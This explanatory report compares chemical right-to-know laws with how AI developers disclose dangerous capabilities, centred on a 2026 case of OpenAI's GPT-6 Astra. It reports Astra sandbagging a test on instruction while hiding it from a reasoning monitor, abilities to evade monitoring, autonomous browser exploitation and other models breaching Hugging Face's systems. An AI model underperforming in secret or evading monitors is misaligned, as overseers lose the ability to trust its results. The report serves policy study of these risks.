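# Disclosing hazardous AI capabilities to staff and the public, and whether disclosure changes behaviour

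## What disclosure is meant to do, and where right-to-know laws came from

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems now tell their employees, governments and the public that some of those systems can do dangerous things, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a weapon. Telling people about a danger has long been a policy tool. Since the 1980s, American law has required employers to tell workers which hazardous chemicals they handle, and factories to tell their neighbours what they store and release. The campaigners and officials behind those laws expected people who knew about a hazard to protect themselves from it, or to press whoever made it to make less of it. There are about forty years of evidence on whether people do so under the chemical laws, and a much shorter record for AI.

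### Terms and audiences

A hazardous capability is something an AI system can do that could cause serious harm, either because someone misuses it or because the system acts outside its instructions. One example is the ability to find an unknown flaw in common software and write a program that exploits it. Disclosure means giving information about a hazard to people who did not have it, whether or not the law requires it. For example, a developer might report in a model's system card that the model found such flaws during testing. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tested capabilities, risks and safeguards. A protective action is any act that lowers a disclosed risk. For example, a hospital that reads the system card might start installing security updates within a day instead of a month. Employees can also take protective action by reporting a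 danger, and voters by backing a candidate because of it.

People in different positions can use the same information differently. The staff of a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) may encounter a hazard before anyone else, because developers use some models inside the company before releasing them, a practice known as internal deployment. An employee who learns that an unreleased model can attack networks can tighten controls on her own experiments, raise the matter with a manager or regulator, refuse to work on the model, resign, or go to the press.

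Members of the public are far more numerous but have weaker tools. They can distrust an unexpected phone call in a relative's voice, stop using a product, join a campaign, write to a representative or vote.

Another audience is organisations with the staff and money to defend themselves, such as hospitals, banks, software makers, laboratories that sell synthetic DNA, and public agencies. They can repair flaws, screen customers and rehearse for an attack. Other AI developers belong in this group too. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) expect a developer that hears of a risk in a rival's model to test its own models for it and revise its safeguards. They also imagine national-security experts in government asking for further tests after receiving a report of new cyber or biological capabilities. The recipients they list are governments,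 other developers and independent experts, and their scheme could work without ordinary employees or citizens doing anything. The chemical right-to-know laws started instead with workers on the shop floor.

### Where the laws came from

The idea that mandatory disclosure can restrain a business is older than right-to-know laws. *The Power of Publicity* (2002) recounts that in 1913 the lawyer Louis Brandeis argued in a series of magazine articles that making companies reveal basic financial information could lead them to reduce risks to the public. He was targeting the hidden fees that J. P. Morgan and other bankers took on sales of shares. Right-to-know laws apply the same idea to physical danger by requiring whoever creates a hazard to inform the workers or the public exposed to it. These laws grew out of a dispute over unlabelled barrels.

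Around 1970, American industrial workers and their employers often did not know what substances the workers were handling. *Improving Workplace Hazard Communication* (Fagotto and Fung, 2003) cites a 1972 federal survey which estimated that 25 million workers, one in four, might be in contact with hazardous substances. For 90 per cent of the chemicals in the workplaces surveyed, neither workers nor employers knew what the trade-name product contained. Managers sometimes withheld the information deliberately. The history *Fighting Toxic Ignorance* (2025) retells an example from a union editor's 1970 book. At an Atlantic Richfield refinery in Houston, the chair of the safety committee asked why managers had painted over the information on barrels and replaced it with a meaningless code. The chair was told that workers who knew the contents would not handle them.

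Unions first sought information about workplace chemicals one contract at a time. In 1973 the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers won an arbitration that compelled the drug maker Ciba-Geigy to disclose the chemical names of hundreds of substances at its plant in McIntosh, Alabama. Workers, doctors and students were also founding local committees on occupational safety and health, beginning with Chicago in 1972. In 1976 two members of a Ralph Nader research group and a New Jersey congressman petitioned the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, for a general right to know. The petitioners argued that workers without basic knowledge of what they worked with could not decide whether to take or keep a job, or whether to seek help from a union or the government against an employer.

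The Philadelphia committee joined the petition after a tyre company refused for more than a year to name the chemicals its workers handled. In 1977 the committee led five local committees in a national petition drive. *Fighting Toxic Ignorance* reports that the committees demanded from the start both the right to know and the right to act on that knowledge. A St Louis union local had already set out such a right to act in 1971, in the form of a contract clause letting members refuse to work with hazardous materials.

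Philadelphia passed the first city ordinance giving information rights to both workers and the general public in January 1981. At a hearing the previous October, a car worker named Bill Kane had opened the valve on a gas canister marked only "X17". It held compressed air, but the councillors did not know that, and they scattered and pleaded to know what they were breathing. OSHA proposed a federal rule, also in January 1981, in the last days of the Carter administration, and withdrew it four weeks later under Reagan. The campaigners turned to the states, and *Fighting Toxic Ignorance* counts ten that had passed laws by August 1983. The Public Interest Law Center's *Community Right to Know* reports that about 18 states and 30 local communities followed Philadelphia.

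This patchwork led to a federal rule, which the petitions had failed to secure. Manufacturers who sold across the country faced the threat of "50 different chemical hazard warning systems", as the paint makers' association put it in comments that OSHA's *Hazard Communication* (1983) reprints. They asked for a single federal rule that would override the rest, and the administration issued one despite its hostility to regulation.

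The Hazard Communication Standard of 25 November 1983 at first covered only manufacturing; lawsuits by the United Steelworkers later extended it to every industry where workers were exposed to hazardous chemicals. Chemical makers and importers had to assess the hazards of their products, label the containers and supply a safety data sheet, which states a chemical's hazards and the precautions against them. Employers had to train their workers and pass the labels and sheets on to them.

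OSHA expected employers to use hazard information to devise better protection and employees to use it to protect themselves. James Valenti, a steelworker, told the agency that informed workers could also assist management and, if that failed, put pressure on it. One firm, Master Chemical, opposed the rule altogether, arguing that customers were already demanding the information and that the market would weed out suppliers who refused. OSHA replied that aerospace manufacturers had found it slow and burdensome to get the same information under voluntary arrangements.

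The agency had little evidence about how informed workers would behave. It acknowledged that much of its other rulemaking was based on scientific studies, while this rule was based mainly on the experience and recommendations of people who took part in the proceedings. Oil companies, unions and physicians all predicted that informed workers would be safer.

The public gained a right to know after two chemical accidents. In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, leaked methyl isocyanate gas and killed thousands of people. About six months later a similar accident happened at a plant in West Virginia. In *More on EPCRA*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) traces the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 to these events. According to EPA's *What is EPCRA?*, the Act requires local committees to write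 emergency plans and facilities to report accidental releases at once. Facilities must also send their safety data sheets and chemical inventories to state and local bodies and to the fire department. Every year they file a form on each listed toxic chemical they make or use above a threshold, and these forms make up the Toxics Release Inventory. A company may keep a chemical's identity secret if it can substantiate a trade-secret claim.

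Californians passed their own law by ballot initiative in November 1986, according to *Proposition 65*, a summary by OEHHA, the state agency responsible for it. The official ballot text, the California Attorney General's *Restrictions on Toxic Discharges into Drinking Water*, forbids any business with ten or more employees to knowingly expose people to a chemical that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm without first giving "clear and reasonable warning". Violations cost up to $2,500 a day. If no prosecutor acts within sixty days of notice, any person may sue in the public interest, and under the original text could keep a quarter of the penalty. A business need not warn anyone if it can show that the exposure poses no significant risk, so it can comply either by printing the warning or by taking the chemical out.

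### Three reasons to disclose

Proposition 65 opens by declaring that Californians have a right to be informed about exposures, to protect themselves, and to deter actions that threaten public health. People defend disclosure in general on much the same grounds, which need to be considered separately because evidence bears on each differently.

One justification for disclosure, respect for the people exposed, doesn't depend on evidence that it changes behaviour. The Center for Progressive Reform holds that right-to-know laws serve liberty and autonomy by letting people know the risks in their choices and decide whether to take them. On this view, a company owes people the truth about a danger even if nobody acts on it, just as a doctor owes a patient a diagnosis even if no treatment will follow.

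Defenders of disclosure may also claim that it leads people to make better choices. Researchers can test this by comparing people who got the information with similar people who did not, and counting how many in each group wore respirators, changed jobs or stopped drinking from a contaminated well.

The remaining claim is that disclosure puts pressure on whoever makes the hazard. The test is whether emissions fell or the manufacturer changed the product's formula, which can happen even if the people at risk never read the disclosure. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, share prices rise when companies disclose good environmental performance and fall when they disclose bad performance, so a manager may clean up only to satisfy investors. A disclosure rule can therefore put pressure on companies even if it doesn't help people make personal choices. Fagotto and Fung's assessment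 of the Hazard Communication Standard leans toward this conclusion.

Advocates easily switch between these grounds for disclosure. When someone shows that hardly anybody used a warning, advocates can fairly reply that people had a right to it anyway, but they are then giving up the claim that the warning made people safer.

### From disclosure to action

Fagotto and Fung advise policymakers to study how information leads to understanding and how understanding leads to action. A fuller account has four steps. First, the disclosure has to reach a person. Second, she has to understand it. Third, she has to believe that the risk is real and that doing something would help. Psychologists call the second belief efficacy, meaning confidence that an action works and that one is able to take it. Fourth, she has to act, even if that means giving up an hour of her time or her career.

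The share of people who act is the product of the shares who get through each link, where each share counts only those who got through the link before:

share who act = reached × understand × believe × act despite the cost

The numbers in this example are illustrative and come from no study. A warning goes out to 1,000 people and reaches 80 per cent of them (800). Of those, 60 per cent (480) understand it. Half of that group (240) believe that the risk is real and that action would help, and one in five of them (48) acts.

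0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.048

That is 48 people in 1,000, from a warning that worked fairly well at every stage except the last. The table shows the effect of perfecting one stage and leaving the others unchanged.

| Link | Illustrative share | People acting, per 1,000, if this link were perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Reached | 0.8 | 60 |
| Understand | 0.6 | 80 |
| Believe | 0.5 | 96 |
| Act despite the cost | 0.2 | 240 |

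Getting the warning to everyone adds only 12 people to the total. Doubling the last share, from 0.2 to 0.4, doubles the total to 96, although most of the people who believe the warning still do nothing. Reach is usually the easiest link to improve, since it takes little more than extra copies of the notice, but in this example it has the least room to raise the total.

This calculation is a simplification. Strengthening one link can weaken another, as when a more frightening warning convinces more people that the danger is real but fewer that they can do anything about it. Some people also act without understanding, like a worker who puts on a mask because the sign shows one. Most importantly, the product measures how many people act, not how much their actions achieve. One purchasing manager who switches to a safer solvent may protect more people than the other 48 combined.

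### How an AI hazard differs from a chemical

A worker who reads the data sheet for a solvent is usually the person who breathes it, and gloves or a better fan will usually help protect her. With AI, the informed person and the endangered person are often different people. An engineer who reads that her company's model can attack hospital networks is at no special risk herself. The danger is to patients, who may never have heard of the model. If she acts, she does so for strangers and at some sacrifice to herself, so AI disclosure can rely much less on the self-interest that OSHA could count on in 1983.

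The harm may also fall on everybody at once. If someone used a model to shut down a national power grid, households with excellent passwords would lose electricity along with careless ones. Anyone who campaigned or resigned to prevent the attack would make that sacrifice alone while the whole country benefited, which gives each person a reason to leave it to somebody else. A reader who concludes that none of her own precautions would help may be right. She drops out of the chain at the belief link, but if she is right, a clearer leaflet will not change her mind, because she has not misunderstood the risk.

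Nobody can opt out of a risk to the power grid the way a worker can, at least in principle, decline a job. The argument from autonomy therefore also has to change, and supports only the weaker claim that people should know what others are exposing them to and have some say in it.

The information itself also differs in two ways. Benzene's toxicity stays the same, but the risks of frontier models, as Kolt and colleagues point out, keep changing because their capabilities are often hard to predict. A system card can therefore become outdated, which mostly doesn't happen to a chemical's data sheet. Disclosing details of a hazardous capability can also increase the danger by helping an attacker, whereas labelling a solvent doesn't make it more toxic. For that reason, Kolt and colleagues want the government bodies that receive such reports to be able to keep them secure.

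The contrast is limited because chemical disclosure also supported collective action. Most people who lived around the Bhopal plant did not work there, but they shared one danger and could take few precautions of their own. Congress responded to that kind of risk with planning committees, fire departments and public registers, rather than relying on each household to protect itself. The Philadelphia campaigners wanted chemical names mainly so that workers could use them in bargaining. For AI, these collective uses of disclosure are probably a better guide than what the chemical record shows about personal precautions such as gloves.

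## What AI developers disclose about dangerous capabilities, and to whom

Between 7 August and 3 September 2026, OpenAI published four documents about the dangers of its model GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders can compare them to see how much of a test finding reaches the public. One easily traced finding is that Astra broke into a widely used web browser in a laboratory test by using previously unknown flaws.

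### The test and the rating

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the test. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the browser's source code, common tools such as debuggers, web access and up to 64 helper agents, and told it to compromise the browser. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas, because OpenAI wanted to know what the model could do alone. After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that ran code outside the browser's sandbox, the sealed compartment meant to contain a hostile web page. The experts then noticed that the version under attack lacked some of the public release's protections and asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours.

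OpenAI judges such results against its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules it wrote for itself. A model reaches the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at this level.

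Words like "many" and "well-defended" leave room for judgement, and the evidence on Astra was mixed. The security firm Irregular tested it on 226 challenges that involved attacking real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, against 34 for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven "Elite" challenges. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws, though OpenAI suspects that the model's training data included some of them. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and got in through a different one it had memorised. The Critical rating therefore depends heavily on OpenAI's own tests, including the browser test and a similar one on an operating system. Irregular's results don't refute those tests, but people who hear only the rating won't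 learn that outside testers found a limit.

Tests can also miss a capability altogether. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound because a better-designed test might draw out more. To check whether Astra could hide what it can do, OpenAI told it to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to conceal that it was doing so. A monitoring program that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of these cases, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, and it concealed nothing on the same test when OpenAI only mentioned the monitor. Still, OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that chose to underperform in secret. If a model did so undetected, OpenAI would have no finding to disclose.

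OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it settled on that rating by 1 September. Before the public launch, the company's Safety Advisory Group received an internal report on safeguards and made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI published a summary of the report without details such as information useful to attackers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of company grades from a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the advisory group.

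### What staff, governments and software makers learned

OpenAI told the public about Astra within a day of reaching its provisional conclusion. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), the company said it was being open with the public and the safety and security communities. It also announced that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

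What OpenAI told its own employees is much less clear. Neither the August notice nor the card's section on internal deployment describes a briefing for staff, though the section does describe controls that staff would have encountered. OpenAI added a test that Astra models had to pass before internal use, restricted access for an initial period before offering them more widely as coding agents, and set up monitoring that alerts people who can stop a job. These documents don't show whether anyone outside the safety teams learned of the finding before the public did, or learned more than the public did. The American chemical standard, by contrast, requires employers to train workers on the hazards they handle.

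Governments also tested models, but even early government testers can receive incomplete information. In August OpenAI promised to work with "relevant government agencies" on testing the model, but did not say whether any of them had heard the news before the public. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, later found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute had limited time and could not finish testing Astra as an agent, carrying out long tasks with tools. Up to 80 per cent of the summaries of the model's reasoning during long simulated cyberattacks were missing from what the institute received.

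OpenAI had Astra write reports on the browser's flaws and patches to fix them, and sent the findings to the browser's maintainers. Of all the recipients, the maintainers had the most specific information and could most directly remove the danger. Repairing the browser would protect millions of people who have never heard of Astra, provided they install the update.

### What reached the public

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the update that announced the Critical rating, mentions the browser, as does the system card published two days later. *Responding to the next frontier* does not mention it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary of about two pages released with the card, describes the model's capabilities only in general terms.

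| Date (2026) | Document | How the browser finding appears |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI, first notice | "Significant advancements" in coding and cybersecurity, with no example |
| 1 September | OpenAI, update | A complete break-in that starts when the browser opens a file. No mention of the time taken or of the weaker first version |
| 3 September | OpenAI, system card | 29 hours against a version with some protections missing, then 12 more against the official release. No product name |
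| 3 September | OpenAI, safety overview | Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems", with no example |

The card gives the most detail, but with its later appendices it is as long as a short book, and few people outside the field are likely to read it. The overview leaves out important qualifications. It does not mention that Irregular failed to breach a fully hardened target. It also omits a caution that OpenAI added to the card on 9 September, that seeing no failures in its alignment tests (tests of whether the model stays within its instructions) does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

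News reports can change the message again. OpenAI's August notice mentioned "expert assessments", but Reuters called them "outside expert assessments" in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, which sounds more independent.

OpenAI gives different reasons for omitting different details from the card. It withheld the browser's name, its configuration and how the attack works because some systems may still be unpatched, a reason that will no longer apply once people have installed the patch. The company also developed detailed scenarios of how someone might use a model to make a biological weapon. It showed them to selected outside experts but will not publish them because they could help someone make such a weapon, a risk that no patch would remove.

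Commercial secrecy is harder to judge from outside, because readers cannot tell a company's motive when it leaves something out without explanation. In its section on training data, OpenAI mentions "diverse datasets" and filtering but lists no sources and gives no reason for the omission. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, discuss other facts that a rival could exploit, such as the share of computing power a company devotes to internal use, which could reveal its research strategy. They accept that companies may also hold back evidence of weak safeguards simply because it is embarrassing.

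Secrecy about the flaws makes it harder for people to defend themselves. A hospital that uses the browser cannot know from the card that its own software was the target. It could still install browser updates promptly, and general advice to do so would tell an attacker nothing new, but the notice, the update and the overview do not give the public that advice. The part of the September update addressed to users warns instead that the new safety checks may interrupt legitimate work, a warning repeated in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Ordinary ChatGPT users were therefore told that Astra was dangerous and might sometimes stop in the middle of a task, but not how to protect themselves.

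### What the law requires

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act are all laws with disclosure rules for frontier developers. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. The table sets out the main duties of the largest developers.

| Rule | What the developer must provide | To whom | How soon |
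|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk | The public | Kept on its website |
| SB 53 | A transparency report on each new frontier model | The public | By the day of release |
| SB 53 | A summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Normally every three months |
| SB 53 | A report of a critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
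| RAISE Act | A framework that covers internal use | The public | Kept on its website |
| RAISE Act | A confidential summary of risk from internal use | New York State | Every three months |
| RAISE Act | A report of a safety incident | New York State | 72 hours |
| EU code | A model report, including how the developer has used the model itself | The EU's AI Office | By release |
| EU code | A report of a serious incident | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

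The third column does not include ordinary employees. SB 53 protects whistleblowers and requires developers to tell staff about that protection, but this notice covers the right to report dangers, not the dangers themselves. The public gets the frameworks and the Californian transparency reports. Governments get nearly everything else, and the EU code calls for published summaries only where they are needed to deal with the risk. In this respect, the AI rules are closer to Kolt and colleagues' scheme than to the chemical laws.

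A developer may redact what it publishes under SB 53 to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. These records give a regulator some means of checking later whether the company removed text for safety or to avoid embarrassment.

The Californian and New York deadlines depend on releases, calendar quarters and incidents, not on when a test first reveals a dangerous capability. Those laws therefore did not require OpenAI's notice of 7 August. A less forthcoming company that made the same discovery just after sending a quarterly summary could wait about three months before telling California. The Future of Life Institute addressed this gap in July by urging OpenAI to commit to notifying authorities whenever a model crosses a risk threshold.

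Notice of actual incidents can take as long. The online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed on 18 June 2026, and the Australian government received notice 84 days later, on 10 September. California allows 15 days, but the comparison is rough because the Californian and European deadlines start when a company learns of an incident. The 84 days could reflect slow detection, slow reporting or both, and a deadline shortens only the reporting. Companies report to an office in California under SB 53 and to European authorities under the EU code, so a company could meet both deadlines without telling the Australian government.

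### Models that only the company uses

Companies publish system cards when they release a model, but they may have been using it for months by then. Charnock and colleagues are concerned with models that do "privileged tasks", which shape the company's own research or infrastructure, such as writing training code, generating data for the next model or running safety tests. If such a model were faulty or an intruder had tampered with it, it could introduce flaws into its successor before anyone outside the company knew that either model existed.

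Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report on such models every 90 days, or sooner if their use changes significantly. The reports would cover what the models can do, what the company uses them for, what safeguards it has and how it governs their use. If a company will answer only a few questions, the paper gives priority to these:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and how will it respond to them?
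- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public ones?
- What safeguards are in place?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

OpenAI's section on the internal deployment of Astra covers the safeguards in general terms and part of the question about monitoring, but gives no figure for human review. OpenAI published it on the day of release, four weeks after pausing some internal work on the model, so it could not have informed anyone about the risk while that risk was purely internal. The August notice disclosed the risk during that period, but in much less detail.

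Companies have reasons to resist such reports. A description of a monitoring system could show an attacker, or a misbehaving model, how to evade it. News that a rival has shifted computing power to automated research might push others to do the same. Charnock and colleagues answer most of these objections by proposing that the public get a general summary while regulators and trusted evaluators get the details in confidence. They point out that companies already publish some of this material. Anthropic described a large jump in the cyber abilities of its Mythos model before releasing it, and reported a 24-hour period of testing before wide internal use.

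The split protects secrets, but the public has to trust whoever sees the rest. The paper concedes that outsiders can hardly check a report without access to the models and systems it describes. Evaluators who have had access have found weaknesses. David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new ones. METR has since assessed the risks of internal deployment at four companies, each of which gave it access to its most capable internal models. Such outside assessments are stronger evidence than any company's description of itself, although the companies chose to take part.

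The *AI Safety Index* is the most recent broad comparison of company openness. Its evidence runs to 3 June 2026, so it predates the Astra disclosures. The panel of seven experts awarded these grades for information sharing:

| Company | Grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind | B- |
| Meta | D+ |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI | D |
| DeepSeek, Mistral | D- |

Only five of the nine companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, and for the first time xAI did not reply. The grades only loosely measure how well a company discloses dangerous capabilities, because they also cover its positions on regulation and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Even so, the gap between the top three companies and the rest is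 wide enough to matter. The public can find out far more about what a model from Anthropic or OpenAI can do than about one from Mistral.

### When it pays not to test

A company cannot disclose what it hasn't found out. The American chemical standard requires manufacturers to classify their products' hazards from existing evidence, but not to test anything. If a manufacturer runs a new study and finds that its solvent damages the liver, it has to put that on the label, while a competitor that runs no study can sell a similar and perhaps equally harmful solvent without the warning.

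A simple calculation shows when ignorance is cheaper. Suppose that a test costs c and has a probability p of finding a hazard. Disclosing and dealing with the hazard would cost the company D, in lost sales, delays and safeguards. Finding it early would save the company B, in accidents and lawsuits avoided. A company that considers only its own money will test if

c + pD < pB

If D is larger than B, this condition can never hold, even when the test is free. For example, using invented figures, if a company has a 20 per cent chance of finding a hazard, and finding it would cost $50 million in disclosure but save $30 million, the company loses $4 million on average by looking, before it has paid for the test. Subsidising the test would not make it worthwhile for the company. A law could make undiscovered hazards more expensive, for instance through liability, or require the test. The problem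 is worst when most of the harm would fall on strangers, because harm to them counts towards B only if they can make the company pay.

OpenAI tested Astra for dangerous capabilities and disclosed what it found, despite substantial consequences for the model. The company paused work, delayed parts of Astra's development and release, limited access to its most advanced cyber functions and took on what it calls "significant compute cost" for monitoring. One likely reason it did so is that its own systems were also at risk. In July, other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, which showed the danger of running such models without knowing what they can do.

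Companies under less scrutiny may make different decisions about testing for dangerous capabilities. The *AI Safety Index* gave Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral an F for risk assessment, and one reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing. These grades do not show that the companies avoided testing on purpose, since they may lack the staff or regard the risks as small. Whatever the reason, a company that has hardly looked for dangerous capabilities has no alarming results to publish.

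Disclosure rules might make developers less willing to look for problems. Charnock and colleagues cite a warning from METR that pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely, in case they find something unflattering. They suggest that outside reviewers could agree to keep their findings confidential. That would make a company more willing to look, but the public would learn less.

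The AI rules share only part of the chemical standard's gap. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk and publish how they do it, which is more than chemical makers have to do, but it lets developers choose the tests. The EU's AI Act goes further and requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would. Even then, the company has some say in how thorough the testing is. One demanding method is to train a model specifically for a dangerous task and measure how well it performs. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had not done this for GPT-5.5. It argued that testing a version without the usual refusals was enough, because outsiders could not obtain the model itself and retrain it. The argument is reasonable, but OpenAI was still deciding for itself how much it needed to know.

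In August, OpenAI tightened its controls because it could not rule out the Critical level, whereas under the chemical standard a maker without evidence of a hazard has nothing to put on the label. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, uncertainty triggers extra controls, and a company gains by testing because a good result could free it from them. If regulators adopted such a rule, it would remove much of the incentive to remain ignorant. At present it is a company policy that OpenAI can rewrite, and the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds.

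## What informed workers did under workplace right-to-know rules

Between 1992 and 2009, while the Hazard Communication Standard was in force, chemical injuries in American workplaces fell faster than other injuries. The evidence that employers changed their purchasing is stronger than the evidence that workers acted on the information they read.

### How the standard works

The standard makes chemical manufacturers responsible for labels and data sheets, and employers for training. The original rules left manufacturers little discretion about cancer warnings, according to Oleinick (2014), in *The Association of the Original OSHA Chemical Hazard Communication Standard with Reductions*. If the International Agency for Research on Cancer classed an ingredient as a known or probable human carcinogen, the label had to carry a cancer warning. If the agency classed it as only a possible carcinogen,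 the warning could appear on the data sheet alone. By 2010 the agency had classed 165 substances as known or probable carcinogens and 249 as possible carcinogens.

OSHA's *Hazard Communication in the 21st Century Workplace* (2004) explains that labels are short because people are less likely to read long ones. The data sheet usually runs to four pages or more, and much of it is for the doctors, nurses and safety engineers who choose protective measures. The maker must add any significant new finding to the sheet within three months. Employers must write a plan for meeting the requirements of OSHA's hazard communication standard and keep the sheets where workers can consult them. By 2004 the standard covered about 650,000 products and more than 30 million workers.

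Many employers did not fully comply with the Hazard Communication Standard. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed a random sample of firms in construction, manufacturing and personal services. GAO's *OSHA Action Needed to Improve Compliance With Hazard Communication Standard* (1991) reports that more than half broke the rules on training, data sheets or labels, compared with about a fifth of large firms. Among firms with fewer than 20 employees, 29 per cent knew little or nothing about the standard. Penalties were also low: in the 2003 fiscal year, OSHA issued just over 7,000 citations under the standard and about $1.3 million in penalties, or roughly $190 a citation. Studies of the standard's results therefore measure the effects of a rule that many employers only partly obeyed.

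### Whether workers could rely on the documents

In 1991 OSHA commissioned two studies of data sheets. In one, a physician and a toxicologist checked 150 sheets against standard reference works.

| Information on the sheet | Share of sheets that got it right |
|---|---|
| Health effects | 37% |
| First aid | 76% |
| Protective equipment | 47% |
| Legal and recommended exposure limits | 47% |
| All four | 11% |

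A worker could follow a safety data sheet exactly and still get hurt. OSHA describes a university researcher who spilled a few drops of dimethylmercury on her hand while wearing the latex gloves that the data sheet recommended. The chemical passes through latex almost instantly, and she died ten months later. At a warehouse in West Helena, Arkansas, firefighters read the sheet for a pesticide before approaching the smoke. The sheet did not mention any danger of explosion, and an explosion killed three of them.

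OSHA regards this evidence as anecdotal because nobody has checked a large, representative sample of sheets. The 150 sheets were also old, and the newer ones among them were more accurate.

In the other study, 91 workers each answered questions about four data sheets, and on average they understood about two-thirds of the health and safety information. They did best with plain instructions, such as how to give first aid or which equipment to wear. They had more trouble working out which organs a chemical damages and whether the harm comes at once or over years. Eighteen of them also tried a simpler card made up of standard phrases, and their average score was 6 to 23 per cent higher than on the sheets. These workers were given the text and questioned about it, so two-thirds is probably more than a busy worker would take in on the job. In GAO's survey, 55 per cent of employers who received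 data sheets thought that all or nearly all of the sheets were too technical for a typical employee.

OSHA says workers should get most of the information they need from labels and training. Barbara Sattler and colleagues reviewed the research on labels for OSHA in 1997 and found so few workplace studies that they relied largely on studies of consumer products, many of them done with college students. According to that research, adding a pictogram to a written warning makes people more likely to comply, and explaining the pictogram once can greatly improve their understanding of it. Symbols are less useful for showing people what to do. People recognised Canada's flame and poison symbols but had difficulty working out which precautions a particular product needed.

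OSHA revised the standard in 2012 to require fixed headings on data sheets and standard pictograms on labels, so today's documents should be easier to follow than the ones in these studies.

### What training added

Studies of training offer the strongest evidence that workers change their own habits. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH, 1998) reviewed 80 of them, most published between 1980 and 1996. Nearly all found that after training, workers knew more about hazards, worked more safely, or both.

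It is much less certain that the safer habits prevented injuries. Injuries are rare at any single employer, so most researchers measured knowledge or behaviour instead. Some of the studies that did find a fall in injuries had no comparison group, and some employers had changed their equipment at the same time. In a 1989 study that NIOSH discusses, Saari and Näsänen trained workers to keep their work areas tidy. Injuries fell sharply, but the improvement in tidiness could explain only a quarter of the fall. The researchers speculated that workers with less clutter around them could pay more attention to other hazards.

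These programmes were also better than the training most workers got. Researchers typically designed them around one site's problems, and some set goals, gave workers regular feedback or offered rewards. NIOSH concluded that such support, particularly from managers, seemed crucial to success, but OSHA's training rules do not require it. An employer could meet the Hazard Communication Standard with much less, and Fagotto and Fung describe some employers' programmes as little more than a video. The research shows that good training can teach workers to protect themselves, but not that the training they received under the standard did so.

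### Injury trends before and after

When OSHA issued the standard in 1983, it predicted that the standard would cut the rate of acute injuries and illnesses from chemical exposure by a cumulative 20 per cent over 20 years. Oleinick examined this prediction with national records from 1992 to 2009 of cases that kept someone off work. He compared chemical injuries with injuries from every other cause, reasoning that both should have declined at the same pace if the standard had no effect. Chemical injuries declined faster. The ranges in the table come from different statistical models.

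| | Average yearly fall, chemical exposures | Average yearly fall, all other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 7.6 to 8.2% | 6.5% |
| Other industries | 6.4 to 7.0% | 5.7% |

A gap of one or two points a year adds up. In the model behind Oleinick's main estimates, the yearly falls in manufacturing were 8.09 per cent for chemical injuries and 6.54 per cent for the rest. Over the 17 years after 1992, those rates give

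(1 − 0.0809)¹⁷ ÷ (1 − 0.0654)¹⁷ ≈ 0.75

so by 2009 the rate of chemical injuries was about 25 per cent lower than it would have been on the general trend.

Oleinick converted the trends into numbers of cases. Outside manufacturing, for example, there were 14,580 chemical cases in 2009, when the chemical injury rate was 29 per cent of its 1992 level. Without that decline, there would have been about 50,250 cases, or 35,670 more. The general trend towards safer work would account for 24,333 of those avoided cases, which leaves 11,337 that the standard might explain.

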